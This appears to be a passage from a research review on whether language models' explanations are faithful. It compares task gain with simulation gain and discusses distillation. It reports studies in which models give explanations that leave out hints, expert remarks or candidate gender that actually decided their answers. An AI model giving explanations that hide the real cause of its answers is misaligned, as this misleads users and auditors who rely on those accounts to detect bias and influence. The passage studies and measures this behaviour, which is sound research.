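| Explanation | What the teacher writes | What produced the answer | Task gain | Simulation gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and faithful | No, because eighths are smaller than sixths | A comparison of the sizes | Rises | Rises |
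| True but unfaithful | No, because eighths are smaller than sixths | A user's remark that the answer is no | Rises | Falls if the remark changes |
| False but faithful | Yes, because 8 is more than 6 | A comparison of the denominators | Falls | Rises |
| False and unfaithful | Yes, because 8 is more than 6 | A user's remark that the answer is yes | Falls | Falls if the remark changes |

The true but unfaithful explanation teaches a student to compare fractions, but it can mispredict the teacher. If the next question is whether 1/9 is larger than 1/5, the explanation predicts a "no", but the teacher will answer "yes" if the user suggests it. When the user's suggestions are always right, the explanation will predict the teacher well, and simulation gain will not show that it is unfaithful.

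A false but faithful explanation teaches the student a rule that gives wrong answers, but it lets a simulator predict the teacher's mistakes. An auditor would want this kind of explanation, and Hase and Potts's method, which trains models to admit a user's influence, rewards it.

These are only tendencies, because a false explanation sometimes leads a student to the right answer. Leakage can also raise either score without making an explanation true or faithful, as happened when highlights encoded a label by their position and when a teacher learned to copy out the solution.

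Luo, Nahian and colleagues (2026), in *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*, tested explanations that mostly left out the real cause of an answer. They added a hint to factual multiple-choice questions, such as a user saying he liked one option, and kept questions where the hint changed the model's answer. On a scale from 0 to 1, Qwen3.5-9B scored 0.23 for acknowledging the hint and Gemma-4-12B scored 0.12. The models' explanations made a simulator's predictions worse, with normalised gains of −8% for Qwen and −19% for Gemma, although the result for Qwen could be due to chance. The hints pointed to options at random, so most of these explanations probably defended a wrong answer and were neither true nor faithful.

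### Which score to use

Task gain is the right score for a tutor, preferably measured on new problems and without the tutor's words in the student's prompt. Simulation gain would reward a tutor for passing on its own mistakes. For example, a tutor that answered that 1/8 is larger than 1/6 would score highest if its students learned to give the same answer.

In a distillation pipeline, task gain measures whether the developers have made a better student. Agreement matters more if they want a cheap replacement for the teacher that behaves just like it, for example because other software depends on the teacher's behaviour.

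Agreement can also stand in for accuracy when there are no gold labels, but only approximately. If a teacher is right 95% of the time and a student agrees with it on 90% of questions, the student's accuracy is between 85% and 95%. But a student that always agreed with its teacher could not outperform it, as the T5 students outperformed PaLM.

Research on distillation has found that students' accuracy sometimes rises with their agreement with the teacher and sometimes falls. In experiments reported in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021), more training data increased agreement, but accuracy fell in one setting and rose slightly in another. The paper notes that agreement and accuracy go together when the student is still much less accurate than its teacher. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found a strong positive correlation between agreement and improvement when training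 data was scarce. A student that still has much to learn can gain from copying a good teacher, but once it has caught up, it would mainly be copying the teacher's mistakes.

Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, compared the two measures for students with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Agreement with the teacher correlated negatively with the students' performance on two sets of arithmetic problems (−0.63 and −0.37) and did not correlate significantly with it on the other mathematics and commonsense tests. They suggest that effective students depart from their teachers.

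However, "performance" in their tables seems to mean improvement rather than final accuracy, because it falls as the students get larger. A weak student can improve a lot and still match the teacher less often than a student that was strong from the start. The negative correlations therefore do not show that disagreeing with the teacher helped students.

An auditor needs simulation gain, measured on questions that vary the influences the auditor is worried about. Luo and colleagues reproduce an example from earlier work in which GPT-3.5 chose between a man and a woman for a nursing job. It favoured the woman in 74% of trials. When the genders were swapped and nothing else changed, it favoured the other candidate, now the woman, in 70%. Its explanations cited skills, personality and age, but never gender. They might teach a student something about what makes a good nurse, but an auditor would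 have to swap the genders to discover the bias.

A good average score is not enough for this purpose, because a hidden influence may affect only a few decisions. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* itself warns that an average may not provide enough assurance where safety is critical.

### Whether predictive explanations are faithful

Researchers disagree about whether an explanation is faithful if it helps people predict a model. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* measures faithfulness by simulation gain, on the principle that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's answers to related questions. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) uses simulation accuracy in the same way. Others claim only that simulation measures how useful explanations are. Hong and Roth treat it this way in their earlier study with human participants, and Sun uses it to estimate how useful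 explanations are to people.

The best evidence for the stronger claim comes from Luo and colleagues' method for making answers match their explanations. A second model removes the parts of a question that the explanation did not mention. The original model then answers the shortened question, so the removed parts cannot influence its answer.

As a causal measure, Luo and colleagues used the correlation between how much each part of a question influenced the answer and how often the explanations cited it. On the questions with hints, their method raised this correlation from 0.27 to 0.87 for Qwen and from 0.34 to 0.92 for Gemma. The predictive measure, normalised simulation gain, also rose, to 21% for Qwen and 13% for Gemma, although the uncertainty around both figures extended to zero.

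An explanation can help with prediction without being faithful, even if every faithful explanation helps. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* accepts this, which is why it compared models' own explanations with those of outsiders.

*What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) argues that a model's behaviour cannot settle the question. In its experiments, stating in the prompt that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option made three models 64 to 68 percentage points more likely to choose that option. Yet three of the four models tested mentioned the expert in at most 1.8% of their explanations. The process that wrote the explanation may not have used the remark, or may have used it without mentioning it, and the explanation would look the same in both cases.

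Evidence from inside the models was also inconclusive. In the strongest case, Eftekharizadeh found a pattern in one model's internal activity that encoded which option the expert had chosen. Altering this pattern changed the model's output while the model explained its answer. But altering a pattern fitted to scrambled labels, which contained no information about the expert's choice, produced an effect 61% to 76% as large.

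*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that an explanation needs a test that could prove it wrong, which means intervening in the model and checking whether its behaviour changes as predicted. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) defends a more lenient standard. On this view, an explanation is a compressed account that can leave out an influence and still let an observer predict the answer, so one that omits a hint may be incomplete without being unfaithful. This defence is reasonable if the hint had only a minor influence, but not if it decided the answer.

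A failed prediction is usually stronger evidence than a successful one. GPT-5.2 broke its stated principle when the men and women in the dilemma swapped places, so the principle could not have been its whole reason. A successful prediction is less conclusive because two models can give the same answers for different reasons. Suppose one model compares fractions by size and another looks them up in a memorised list. The explanation that eighths are smaller than sixths predicts both models' answers equally well for fractions on the list, but it is faithful only for the model that compares sizes. An auditor could rely on it for both models on the listed fractions, but it might fail for the second model on any others.
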